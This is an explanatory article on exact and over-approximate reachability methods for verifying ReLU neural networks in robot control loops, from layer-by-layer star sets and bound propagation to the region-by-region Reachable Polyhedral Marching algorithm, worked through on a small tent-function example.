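# Verifying neural networks in robotic perception-action loops: reachability methods and their speed

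## What does it mean to verify a neural network in a perception-action loop?

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that proves statements about what a trained network can output. The typical statement is that if the input lies in a set X, then the output lies in a set Y (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019, in the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*). For an aircraft, X might contain every position and heading possible at the start of a manoeuvre, and Y the commands considered safe there. Verification is harder for robots because they run their networks many times a second and each output helps determine the next input.

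### The loop and its learned parts

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, describe one turn of such a loop. A sensor, for instance a camera or a lidar, produces a reading that depends on the true state of the robot. A perception network turns the reading into an estimate of that state, and a controller turns the estimate into a command. The robot then moves according to its dynamics (the rules that give its next state from its present state and the command), the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle starts again. Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, call this a perception-action loop. For the purpose of proof the whole chain collapses into one function,

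x(t+1) = F(x(t)),

where x(t) is the state at time step t and F stands for one full turn.

Any part of F may be a neural network. An extreme case comes from Vincent and Schwager (2022), in the extended *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, who modelled an aircraft taxiing along a runway. The state has two components, the distance from the centreline and the heading error. A camera on the wing photographs the runway, and a single network maps the image to a rudder angle, so that perception and policy are one piece. No physical formula gives the image that the camera will record in a given state, so a second network, trained for the purpose, generates it. The equations of motion are simple, but Vincent and Schwager trained a third network to reproduce them in steps of a fifth of a second. Chained together, the three give

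x(t+1) = f_dyn( x(t), f_ctrl( f_obs( x(t) ) ) ),

which is again a single neural network. A proof about this F holds for the learned camera and the learned aircraft. How closely those resemble the real ones is a separate matter, and no amount of computation on F will settle it.

More often only the controller is learned. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) write the possible next states of such a system as x + (f(x) + u(x) + ε)·δ, where x is the current state, f the system's known motion, u the network's command, ε any disturbance from a given set and δ the length of the time step. The specification consists of a set of initial states, a set of goal states, a set of unsafe states and a number of steps T. The system passes if every path from the initial set reaches the goal set within T steps and stays out of the unsafe set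 throughout. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses nearly the same definition, but allows the unsafe set to change from step to step, which is necessary when the obstacle moves.

Requirements of this sort are closed-loop properties because they concern the whole system's path over time. An open-loop property concerns a single evaluation of the network, with no feedback. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) makes the same distinction. A controller can satisfy an open-loop property at every input and still steer the robot into a wall if the property doesn't capture what is needed to avoid the collision.

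### ReLU networks

The exact methods apply to ReLU networks, a restricted but very common family. Each hidden neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The last layer only computes weighted sums. A hidden neuron is on when z is above 0 and off otherwise. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which hidden neurons are on and which are off.

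When the activation pattern is fixed, neurons that are off output zero and neurons that are on output z unchanged, so the layers combine into a single affine map Cx + d, where C is a matrix and d is a constant vector. Each z is also an affine function of the input x, so the condition that it keeps its sign is a linear inequality. The inputs that satisfy these inequalities for every neuron form a convex polyhedron, called a linear region. A ReLU network is therefore a piecewise-affine function. Its linear regions cover the input space and overlap only along their faces. Each region has one affine map, and the maps agree wherever two regions meet.

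Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of "linear region" in the literature, no two of them equivalent. Some definitions use the activation pattern, while others use only the function, so that two neighbouring polyhedra with the same affine map count as one region. Verification tools work pattern by pattern, so for them a linear region is a set of inputs that share one activation pattern.

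Two hidden neurons are enough for an example. Take

F(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1.

Up to x = 0.5 the second neuron is off and F(x) = 2x. Beyond 0.5 both neurons are on, and F(x) = 2x − 4(x − 0.5) = 2 − 2x. The graph is a tent with its peak of 1 at x = 0.5, and there are two linear regions, [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1]. The first neuron is also off at x = 0, but the formula 2x still holds there, so that point needs no region of its own. The function is well known in deep learning theory. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, called it the mirror map and used it to show what depth adds to a network. His version applies one more ReLU to the output, which changes nothing on [0, 1]. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) calls it the "hat function". Its inputs and outputs both lie between 0 and 1, so F can also serve as a complete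 but very small loop in which the state is one number and F gives the next state.

### Testing, and what a proof adds

Suppose states from 0.9 to 1 are unsafe. An engineer who tests the starting states 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 gets the next states 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. All six tests pass, but a tenth of all starting states lead to the unsafe set in one step. The engineer can find them by solving for x in each linear region. Where F(x) = 2x, the condition 0.9 ≤ 2x ≤ 1 gives 0.45 ≤ x ≤ 0.5. Where F(x) = 2 − 2x, the condition 0.9 ≤ 2 − 2x ≤ 1 gives 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.55. Together these make the interval [0.45, 0.55].

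That interval is the backward reachable set, or preimage, of [0.9, 1], which is the set of all inputs x for which F(x) lies in [0.9, 1]. The forward reachable set, or image, of a set of inputs consists of all outputs F(x) for x in that set. For example, the forward reachable set of [0.4, 0.6] is [0.8, 1].

Either set can prove safety. If the robot starts in [0, 0.4], its next state lies in [0, 0.8], which does not overlap the unsafe set. Equivalently, the starting set [0, 0.4] does not overlap the backward set [0.45, 0.55]. Disturbances complicate the backward direction because one state may have several successors, so Akinwande and colleagues distinguish the states that *may* reach a target from those that *must*. The cautious choice is to use every state that may reach an unsafe target, but only the states that must reach a goal.

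The six passed tests were badly placed. Fifty random starting states would miss the interval [0.45, 0.55] only about one time in two hundred. But if the unsafe set were shrunk to [0.999999, 1], its preimage would be a millionth of the input range, and a million random draws would miss it with a probability of about 37%. The region-by-region calculation would still take only two lines. With a real network, nobody knows beforehand how small the dangerous part of the input range is, or whether there is one.

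Liu and colleagues note that the input space is effectively infinite, so no test campaign can cover it. *Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (2020) adds that more samples without a failure raise confidence, but proving that no failure exists may take a prohibitively large or infinite number of them. Industry still relies on sampling because it scales, as Akinwande and colleagues note. This is reasonable for a system too large for any other method. Watson and colleagues put perception networks at millions or billions of parameters, while verification generally works only on networks of modest size.

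### Linear programs, exact sets and larger ones

Most exact methods use linear programs, which find the largest or smallest value of a linear expression whose variables satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Standard solvers handle such problems quickly. Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, the output is affine and the region itself is defined by linear inequalities, so finding the largest value of an output there is a linear program. For the tent, maximising 2x subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 gives 1, and so does maximising 2 − 2x subject to 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1, which proves that no input produces an output above 1. According to *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020), verifiers that first compute the whole output set, which is a union of polytopes (bounded polyhedra), then solve several linear programs to check whether that set lies inside Y.

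An exact method computes the reachable set itself. It takes less computation to find an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the reachable set. The simplest way to get one is interval arithmetic, which keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. For inputs in [0.4, 0.6], the first neuron of the tent outputs a value in [0.4, 0.6] and the second a value in [0, 0.1]. The tent's output is twice the first minus four times the second, so interval arithmetic gives [0.4, 1.2], whereas the true set is [0.8, 1]. The interval is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, even though both depend on x. To reach 1.2, x would have to be 0.6 for the first neuron and at most 0.5 for the second.

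Whether the slack matters depends on the property. The interval [0.4, 1.2] proves safety with very little computation if only outputs above 1.3 are unsafe. If the limit is 1.1 instead, the same interval raises a false alarm, and the verifier must refine its bounds or stop without an answer.

Liu and colleagues classify verifiers by soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. Over-approximation preserves soundness because the computed set contains every reachable output, including any that violate the property. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it also decides every case, never answering "unknown" or reporting a violation where there is none. When a property fails, the most useful answer is a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y, because anyone can check it by running the network once. Many solvers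 report SAT when they find a counterexample and UNSAT when they prove there is none.

### Why exactness is affordable at all

A network with N hidden neurons has 2^N conceivable activation patterns. Each of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, has 300 hidden neurons and therefore about 2 × 10^90 conceivable patterns, too many to check one by one.

Far fewer patterns occur, because neurons that depend on the same input do not switch independently. In the tent, if x can be any real number, the pattern "first off, second on" would need x ≤ 0 and x > 0.5 at once, so only three of the four patterns exist. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives the general count for a single hidden layer. Each neuron switches along a hyperplane, and m hyperplanes in general position cut an n-dimensional space into C(m,0) + C(m,1)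 + … + C(m,n) pieces, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i hyperplanes out of m. With m = 2 and n = 1 the sum is 3, which matches the tent. When m is much larger than n, the sum is close to m^n/n!. For 300 neurons and the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, it is about 2 × 10^10, which is eighty orders of magnitude smaller than 2^300.

In deeper networks, the switching surfaces of later layers bend wherever they cross those of earlier layers, and carefully chosen weights can make the number of regions grow exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick proved that such networks are not typical. For random weights, under mild conditions, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (T·N)^n/n!, where T is a constant that depends on how steep the network's slopes are and how tightly its biases cluster. Many regions can arise only if a typical neuron switches on and off repeatedly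 as the input moves, which requires very steep or very well coordinated slopes. Random initialisation produces neither, and training does not seem to either. When Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on images of handwritten digits, the number of regions in a two-dimensional slice started near N²/2 and changed little.

This argument is about averages, so it may not hold for a particular network. Vincent and Schwager report that networks of a few hundred neurons can have between a hundred thousand and a million regions in a given input set, and that no known method estimates the number accurately without listing them. Stargalla and colleagues proved that computing the exact number is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the network unless a widely held conjecture is false. Reachability itself is NP-complete "even for the simplest neural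 networks", according to the title of a 2021 paper by Sälzer and Lange, cited in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022). Every complete verifier can therefore be expected to be slow on some inputs, and the practical difference between verifiers is which inputs those are.

A verifier's running time means little without a description of its task. The verifier may have had to find one counterexample or prove that none exists, and it may have examined one evaluation of a network or fifty in a row. The fastest method for verifying a robot's control loop may therefore depend on the task.

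## How do layer-by-layer methods compute what a network can output?

A layer-by-layer method runs the network on a whole set of inputs at once. It starts with a polytope of inputs, computes the set of values that the first layer can produce, passes that set to the second layer, and continues to the output. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, proved that if the set entering a ReLU layer is a union of polyhedra, then so is the set leaving it. The method becomes difficult to use when that union contains many polyhedra.

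### Three operations at each layer

The first operation is the affine map, which takes each point x of the set to Wx + b, where W is the layer's weight matrix and b its constants. This map can stretch, turn or flatten a polytope but cannot bend it, so the result is another polytope. Each point in the new polytope has one coordinate per neuron, and coordinate i is the value z of neuron i before the ReLU.

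The method then applies the ReLU one neuron at a time. If a neuron's z is at least 0 everywhere in the set, the ReLU changes nothing and the method moves on. If z takes both signs, the method splits the set in two along the hyperplane z = 0.

The third operation, projection, applies to any set or part of a set where z is negative. The neuron outputs 0 there, so the method sets that coordinate to zero and leaves the others unchanged. After processing every neuron in the layer, the method passes the pieces to the next layer.

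For the earlier tent function, F(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), with inputs from 0 to 1, the hidden layer's affine map sends x to (x, x − 0.5). The input interval becomes a line segment from (0, −0.5) to (1, 0.5). The first coordinate is never negative, so the first neuron causes no cut. The second coordinate changes sign at (0.5, 0), so the method cuts the segment there. It sets the second coordinate to 0 on the lower piece, which then runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0), and leaves the upper piece, from (0.5, 0) to (1, 0.5), unchanged. These two pieces are the images of the tent's two linear regions. The output layer computes twice the first coordinate minus four times the second, which rises from 0 to 1 along the first piece and falls from 1 to 0 along the second. The forward reachable set is therefore [0, 1].

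Xiang and colleagues used a less efficient algorithm. It lists all 2^n activation patterns of a layer with n neurons and computes, for each piece and each pattern, the part of the piece that produces the pattern. Most of these parts are empty. Their test network had random weights, three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons each, so each piece required 128 checks per layer. The output set could have had as many as 2^49 pieces, about 560 trillion, but it had 1,250. The computation took about 21 minutes on a personal computer, or 12 minutes on four cores. In each 50-neuron layer of ACAS Xu, the algorithm would have to check about 10^15 patterns for every piece.

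A better method is to process each layer one neuron at a time, as Tran, Musau and colleagues did in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2019). They first use linear programs to find the smallest and largest value of each z in the layer. A neuron that is always on then needs no further computation, and only a neuron that can switch between on and off may produce a second piece. The order of the neurons within a layer affects the intermediate sets but not the final one.

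### How to store a piece

A program can store a polytope as a list of half-spaces (linear inequalities) or as a list of vertices. Cutting is easy with half-spaces, because it only adds an inequality. Affine maps and projections are easy with vertices, because the program can move each vertex separately, but they are hard with half-spaces. An exact method needs all three operations at every layer, so it keeps converting between the two lists. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, blame the slowness of the early polytope methods on these conversions and on the linear programs that test whether a hyperplane cuts a piece. The two lists can also differ greatly in length. A five-dimensional box has 10 half-spaces and 32 vertices, but a fifty-dimensional box has 100 half-spaces and about 10^15 vertices.

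A star set removes the need for conversion. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), write a set as

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Cα ≤ d },

where c is a centre, the v's are basis vectors, and Cα ≤ d is a list of linear inequalities on the coefficients α. Each of the three operations touches only part of this description:

- An affine map changes c to Wc + b and each v to Wv, and leaves the inequalities alone.
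- A cut adds one inequality on α and leaves c and the v's alone.
- A projection sets one entry of c and of every v to zero.

For the tent, the input star has c = 0, a single basis vector v = 1 and the constraint 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, so α is the input x. After the affine map, c is (0, −0.5) and v is (1, 1). The cut makes two copies, one with α ≤ 0.5 and one with α ≥ 0.5. Projection changes the first copy to c = (0, 0) and v = (1, 0). The output layer then turns the copies into {2α : 0 ≤ α ≤ 0.5} and {2 − 2α : 0.5 ≤ α ≤ 1}, which are the tent's two affine formulas, each with its region.

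Because α still represents the input after the last layer, a star also gives the backward reachable set. Requiring an output of at least 0.9 restricts α to between 0.45 and 0.5 in the first star and between 0.5 and 0.55 in the second, which matches the preimage found by solving for x. Tran and colleagues prove that this works in general, so when a property fails, their method can return every counterexample in the input set.

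Star methods still solve linear programs to decide which neurons can switch. Each program is small, because the exact method never adds coefficients and an ACAS Xu star has only five. But every cut adds a constraint, and the method may have to test a great many stars, each at hundreds of neurons.

Yang and colleagues also avoid these programs. They store each piece as a polytope in the input space, together with the affine map the network has applied to it so far. A neuron's hyperplane z = 0 cuts the piece if the piece has vertices on both sides of it. To check this, they translate the hyperplane back into the input space and compute which side each vertex lies on, which takes a few multiplications instead of an optimisation.

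To find the vertices of both halves after a cut, the method has to look up which vertices are joined by edges. It looks this up in the face lattice, which lists all faces of the polytope, from vertices and edges up to the polytope itself, and records which faces contain which. For example, a tetrahedron has four vertices, six edges and four triangles. A plane that separates one vertex from the other three crosses the three edges that meet at that vertex, which gives three new vertices. It also crosses the three triangles that contain those edges, giving three new edges, and the solid itself, giving one new triangle. Each new face has one dimension less than the face it came from, and the new faces contain one another just as the old ones did. Once the method has computed the three crossing points, it can therefore build the lattices of both halves from the original lattice without further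 geometric calculation.

The drawback is the number of faces. A box in d dimensions has 3^d faces, counting the box itself, which is 243 for five inputs and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Yang and colleagues concede that the lattice becomes complicated in high dimensions. The method suits a controller that reads a few numbers but is impractical for a network that reads raw images.

Where the face-lattice method does apply, it can be much faster than star sets. On a network with two inputs and 500 hidden neurons, Yang and colleagues' face-lattice program took 25 seconds, while NNV, the tool that implements star sets, took 635. Both found 16,760 pieces. On a network of 2,292 neurons, made by unwinding a controller together with a model of the system it controls, the face-lattice program was only about twice as fast, taking 837 seconds against 1,690.

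These figures depend on how the two tools were programmed as well as on their data structures, and the programming may matter more. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, kept star sets but rewrote the search in a tool named nnenum. On one ACAS Xu task, it examined the same 338,600 pieces as NNV about 150 times faster. Part of the gain comes from avoiding linear programs. With each star, nnenum stores a zonotope that contains it. A zonotope is the image of a box under an affine map, and a simple sum gives its largest and smallest value in any direction. If the zonotope lies on one side of z = 0, so does the star, and the tool needs no linear program. Otherwise, it computes z at a sample point stored with the star. This establishes one sign that z can take, so a single linear program is usually enough to check the other.

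### Finishing a layer or finishing a piece

The original star method finishes each layer for all pieces before it starts the next. This breadth-first order keeps every piece in memory, and no piece reaches the output until most of the work is done. The algorithm of Xiang and colleagues computes the whole output set before it compares any of it with the unsafe set.

The three operations do not require this order, because after a cut neither half affects what happens to the other. Bak and colleagues therefore take one half through all the remaining layers before returning to the other. nnenum checks each piece against the unsafe set as soon as it reaches the output, and stops at the first overlap. With the tent and an unsafe set of [0.9, 1], this depth-first search can take the lower piece to the output, find that its image is [0, 1], and report a violation without mapping the upper piece.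 The saving in memory is larger. If every piece split twenty times in a row, a breadth-first search would end up holding about a million pieces, while a depth-first search would never hold more than 21.

Layer-by-layer methods don't always have to compute the whole output set before they can answer. Xiang and colleagues' algorithm does, but nnenum, which uses the same three operations, can stop when it finds a violation. Exact enumeration in general needs the whole set only when the network is safe, because a proof of safety has to account for every piece, whatever the order. Measurements by Bak and colleagues fit this. Within a limit of ten minutes per task, they completed about 90 of 180 ACAS Xu tasks breadth-first and about 120 depth-first. The difference came mainly from unsafe networks, and on safe ones the two orders took similar time. An unsafe network doesn't guarantee an early stop.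 In one task, whose input set was the entire input space, nnenum went through hundreds of millions of pieces before it found a violation.

Computing the whole output set is sometimes worth the extra time. Yang and colleagues reuse one computed output set to check several properties that share an input set. For one ACAS Xu network, they also computed all the inputs that violate a property, which form a union of 104 polytopes. But for a network with a single layer of 1,000 neurons, their method took 803 seconds to compute 192,709 pieces, while the solver Marabou, which only decides whether an unsafe output exists, took 157 seconds.

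Yang and colleagues use a mixed order, running the first layers breadth-first and then handing each piece to a separate process, which takes it through the rest of the network. They chose this because starting new parallel processes at every layer made Python copy its memory each time.

### Over-approximation

A verifier can avoid the growing number of pieces by giving up exactness and keeping a single, larger set at each layer. Intervals require the least computation. For tent inputs in [0, 1], the first neuron outputs a value in [0, 1] and the second a value in [0, 0.5]. Twice the first minus four times the second gives [−2, 2], although the true output is [0, 1].

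Tran, Musau and colleagues found that errors of this kind build up quickly from layer to layer. In their small two-layer example, one output can reach at most 0.5, but bounding each layer by a box gives an upper bound of 2.5. They also tried a compromise that computes exactly until the number of pieces passes a user-chosen limit, then merges overlapping pieces into boxes and continues with those.

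Tighter methods keep a linear relation between a neuron's output y and its z. If z can range from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three inequalities describe a triangle around the graph of the ReLU. For the second neuron of the tent, l = −0.5, u = 0.5 and z = x − 0.5, so the last inequality becomes y ≤ x/2. The output, 2x − 4y, is therefore at least 2x − 2x = 0. It is also at most 2x, because y ≥ 0, and at most 2 − 2x, because y ≥ x − 0.5. The smaller of these two upper bounds is never more than 1, so the triangle gives exactly [0, 1] without any cuts.

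Methods differ in how much of the triangle they use. The approximate star sets of Tran and colleagues keep all three sides. This adds one coefficient and three constraints to the star for every neuron that might switch, so the linear programs grow with the depth of the network. Zonotope methods put a parallelogram around the graph, which includes more outputs the network cannot produce but needs no linear programs. Bound propagation, used by tools such as DeepPoly and CROWN, keeps one line above the graph and one below it. It substitutes these lines from layer to layer with matrix multiplications, which run fast on graphics processors.

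With only one line below the graph, the choice of slope matters. The bound y ≥ s·z is valid for any slope s between 0 and 1. For the tent, s = 0 gives an upper bound of 2x and s = 1 gives 2 − 2x, both of which can be as large as 2. But s = 0.5 gives 2x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1, the true maximum. The tool alpha-beta-CROWN tunes such slopes, the "alpha" in its name, by gradient ascent.

The tent on [0, 1] is an easy case because only one neuron is undecided, meaning its z can take either sign. On [−1, 1], both neurons are undecided. The true outputs still lie in [0, 1], but the triangles give [−1, 1.5]. The upper bound of 1.5 occurs at x = 0.5, where the triangle allows the first neuron to output 0.75 although its true output is 0.5.

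The methods differ clearly on networks with 300 neurons. *NNV* (2020), the paper on the star-set tool, reports results for an ACAS Xu property that 42 of the 45 networks satisfy. Approximate star sets proved it for 29 networks, zonotopes for two, and DeepPoly-type bounds for none. Crude bounds are enough, though, when the unsafe set is far from the network's outputs. Bak and colleagues point to another ACAS Xu property, which forbids an output above 1,500, and on one of the networks that output never exceeds 1. Over-approximation proves such a property almost at once, while enumeration still has to visit every piece.

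### Branch and bound

A verifier whose bound is too loose can split the problem and bound each part separately. It drops every part where the bound proves the property and splits the others again. This procedure, called branch and bound, can split either the input set or the neurons.

Suppose tent outputs above 1.1 are unsafe, the input set is [0, 1], and the verifier uses intervals. Its first upper bound is 2, so it halves the input set. On [0, 0.5] the second neuron is off and the bound is 1, which proves that half safe. On [0.5, 1] the bound is still 2. The verifier keeps halving any interval it can't prove safe and finishes with six intervals, the narrowest of them 1/32 wide and next to the peak. If the unsafe threshold is 1 instead of 1.1, the verifier never finishes, because the upper bound on an interval of width w that starts at 0.5 is 1 + 2w, which is above 1 for every positive w.

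Splitting a neuron avoids this problem. The verifier treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and in each case the neuron's triangle shrinks to a line. On the harder input set [−1, 1], again with every output above 1 unsafe, the triangles give an upper bound of 1.5, so the verifier splits the second neuron. If that neuron is off, then x ≤ 0.5, the first neuron outputs at most 0.5, and the network outputs at most 1. If it is on, then x ≥ 0.5 and the network outputs 2 − 2x, which is also at most 1. The proof needs only two cases, although the tent has three linear regions on [−1, 1], because the bound holds whether the first neuron is on or off.

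Branch and bound on neurons is complete because the network has finitely many neurons. In the worst case the verifier splits all of them, which makes the network affine in each case, so a linear program gives the exact answer. The method therefore searches the same tree of on/off choices as exact enumeration, but it can abandon a branch as soon as a bound settles it. If the bounds settle no branch before every neuron is split, computing them only adds time. This is a realistic risk, since Bak and colleagues' enumeration was often faster than the refinement tools of the time on the harder ACAS Xu tasks.

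### What current tools combine

Most recent verifiers combine these ideas. The following table draws on each team's description of its own tool, as reproduced in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| Tool | Sets or bounds | Splitting and other steps | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | Linear bounds on a graphics processor | Branch and bound on inputs or neurons, cutting planes, and mixed-integer programming for small networks | 1 |
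| NeuralSAT | Over-approximation inside a logic solver | Search over neuron states that learns from each contradiction which combinations to skip | 2 |
| PyRAT | Several kinds of zonotope | Branch and bound on inputs for small problems, on neurons for larger ReLU networks | 3 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, many at once on a graphics processor | Simultaneous splitting of inputs and neurons, with repeated narrowing around the unsafe inputs | 4 |
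| NNV | Star sets | A search for counterexamples by simulation, then tighter and tighter over-approximations, then exact analysis where possible | 5 |
| nnenum | Star sets, zonotopes and linear bounds | Several levels of over-approximation, with completeness for ReLU networks | 6 |

PyRAT chooses what to split based on how many inputs the network has. Halving each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but an image has thousands of pixels, and halving each of them would give too many boxes to check.

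NNV and nnenum both began with exact enumeration, and both now try over-approximation first. Bak and colleagues expected this change in 2020. They had run nnenum on perception networks with thousands of neurons and succeeded only when the input set was small enough. They concluded that enumeration was the wrong approach for such networks because the number of pieces grows too quickly. The change has a drawback for anyone studying a control loop, because branch and bound returns a verdict on one property, sometimes with a counterexample, but not the reachable set that the next time step would need as its input.

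The rankings in the table are weak evidence about speed. In 2025, a tool earned the same points whether it finished in a second or just before the time limit. The organisers added up scores over all benchmarks, and a tool earned nothing on those it did not enter. Alpha-beta-CROWN and PyRAT entered every benchmark, while nnenum ran on twelve and CORA on nine. Under an alternative scoring scheme, NNV and nnenum would have swapped places.

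## How does the region-by-region method work?

A region-by-region method runs the whole network on a single input instead of pushing sets through the layers. It then finds the linear region around that input and crosses the region's faces into neighbouring regions until it has no new region left to enter. Vincent and Schwager presented the version built for control loops, Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM), at a robotics conference in 2021 and published an extended journal version in 2025.

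### From one input to one region

RPM first runs the network on one input and notes the activation pattern. While the pattern stays the same, applying the ReLU in hidden layer i amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix Λᵢ, which has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. The z values of layer i are therefore an affine function of the input,

zᵢ = Aᵢx + rᵢ.

If Wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and constants of layer i, the coefficients follow one layer at a time:

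A₁ = W₁,  r₁ = b₁,

Aᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ₊₁ΛᵢAᵢ,  rᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ₊₁Λᵢrᵢ + bᵢ₊₁.

Each hidden neuron has one row a of Aᵢ and one entry r of rᵢ. If the neuron is on, the region lies in the half-space a·x + r ≥ 0, and if it is off, in the half-space a·x + r ≤ 0. A network with N hidden neurons gives N half-spaces, and the region is their intersection. Strictly, an "on" neuron needs a·x + r > 0, but Vincent and Schwager include the boundary because the neuron outputs 0 there in either state.

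For a network with L layers, the last step of the same calculation gives the affine map on the region, F(x) = Cx + d, where C = A_L and d = r_L.

Joining two copies of the tent function, F(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), end to end gives F(F(x)), the state two time steps after x. This is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. If y is the output of the first copy, neurons 1 to 4 have the z values x, x − 0.5, y and y − 0.5.

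Suppose the input set is [0, 1] and RPM starts at x = 0.1. Neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off, so y = 2x = 0.2. Neuron 3 is then on, and neuron 4 is off because its z = −0.3. Under this pattern, the four half-spaces are x ≥ 0, x ≤ 0.5, 2x ≥ 0 and 2x ≤ 0.5. The network outputs 2y, so its map in this region is 4x.

The starting input must lie strictly inside a region, not on a face. At x = 0, for example, neurons 1 and 3 both have z = 0 and count as off, so RPM would use the pattern of the region to the left, which lies outside the input set.

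### Keeping only the real faces

Most of the half-spaces that describe a region have boundaries that do not touch it. RPM has to discard these half-spaces because the region has neighbours only across its faces.

RPM first scales every half-space to a standard form and deletes duplicates. In the example, 2x ≥ 0 and the lower limit of the input set are both the same half-space as x ≥ 0, so RPM keeps only one of the three. Vincent and Schwager insist on removing duplicates first because, if RPM tested two copies against a list that contained both, each would look unnecessary because of the other, and the region could lose a face.

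A half-space can also be redundant without being a duplicate. To test the half-space a·x ≤ b, RPM removes it from the list and solves a linear program that maximises a·x subject to the others. If the maximum is at most b, the other half-spaces imply this one, and RPM leaves it out. For x ≤ 0.5, the linear program maximises x subject to x ≥ 0, x ≤ 0.25 and x ≤ 1. The maximum is 0.25, so x ≤ 0.5 is redundant. RPM keeps x ≤ 0.25 because x could rise to 1 without it. The upper limit of the input set, x ≤ 1, is also redundant. The remaining half-spaces, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0.25, define the region [0, 0.25].

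### Crossing to the neighbours

The face at x = 0 is the edge of the input set, so RPM doesn't cross it. The face at x = 0.25 belongs to neuron 4. Turning that neuron on gives the pattern of the neighbouring region, and RPM adds the pattern to a list of regions to visit, unless it has visited the region before or the pattern is already on the list. It then takes the next pattern from the list and repeats all the steps. When the list is empty, it has found the following regions:

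| Region | Neurons 1, 2, 3, 4 | Their half-spaces | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.25] | on, off, on, off | x ≥ 0, x ≤ 0.5, x ≥ 0, x ≤ 0.25 | 4x |
| [0.25, 0.5] | on, off, on, on | x ≥ 0, x ≤ 0.5, x ≥ 0, x ≥ 0.25 | 2 − 4x |
| [0.5, 0.75] | on, on, on, on | x ≥ 0, x ≥ 0.5, x ≤ 1, x ≤ 0.75 | 4x − 2 |
| [0.75, 1] | on, on, on, off | x ≥ 0, x ≥ 0.5, x ≤ 1, x ≥ 0.75 | 4 − 4x |

Of the sixteen conceivable patterns, RPM has computed only the four that matter.

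Only neuron 2 changes state at x = 0.5. When it turns on, y changes from 2x to 2 − 2x, which changes the half-spaces of the neurons in later layers. Neuron 4 stays on, but its half-space changes from x ≥ 0.25 to x ≤ 0.75. RPM therefore recomputes the half-spaces for every region.

The search cannot miss a region if the input set is convex. A straight line between any two regions stays inside the input set, and a small shift of its end points can keep it off corners and edges. The line then passes from region to region only through faces, so a chain of neighbours connects the two regions.

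### Why one flip is not always enough

In the example, each crossing flips exactly one neuron. If the input set is [−1, 1] instead, neurons 1 and 3 both switch at x = 0. To the left of 0, neuron 1 is off and y is 0 everywhere, so neuron 3 has z = 0 and is off too.

Suppose RPM arrives at this face from the left and flips only neuron 1, whose half-space x ≤ 0 forms the face. The new pattern has neuron 1 on, which requires x ≥ 0, and neuron 3 off, which requires 2x ≤ 0. Only the point x = 0 meets both conditions, so the search finds a single point instead of the interval [0, 0.25].

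Neuron 3 causes the problem because its half-space on the left is 0 ≤ 0. Vincent and Schwager call such a constraint degenerate and report that it is common in practice. It excludes nothing in this region, but it may exclude points in a neighboring region.

Their 2021 algorithm handles this by rechecking two groups of neurons, layer by layer: those whose half-space forms the crossed face, and those with a degenerate constraint. It recomputes each one's z using the new states of the earlier layers. If z is zero throughout the new region, the algorithm sets the neuron to off. Otherwise, it switches the neuron's state. This rule gives the right answer for neuron 3, but it would give the wrong one for a neuron that computes z = −ReLU(x), which is 0 on the left and −x on the right. That neuron is off on both sides, but the rule would turn it on.

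The journal version closes this gap with a theorem on neighbouring activation patterns. Let a·x = b be the face between regions P and P′, with P on the side where a·x ≤ b.

- If a neuron's half-space in P is neither a·x ≤ b nor degenerate, the neuron has the same state in P′.
- If it is one of these, then the neuron's half-space in P′ is either the reversed one, a·x ≥ b, or degenerate, and RPM chooses the state that makes this true.

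For the neuron with z = −x on the right, the reversed half-space is x ≥ 0. The neuron is off when x ≥ 0, so RPM leaves it off.

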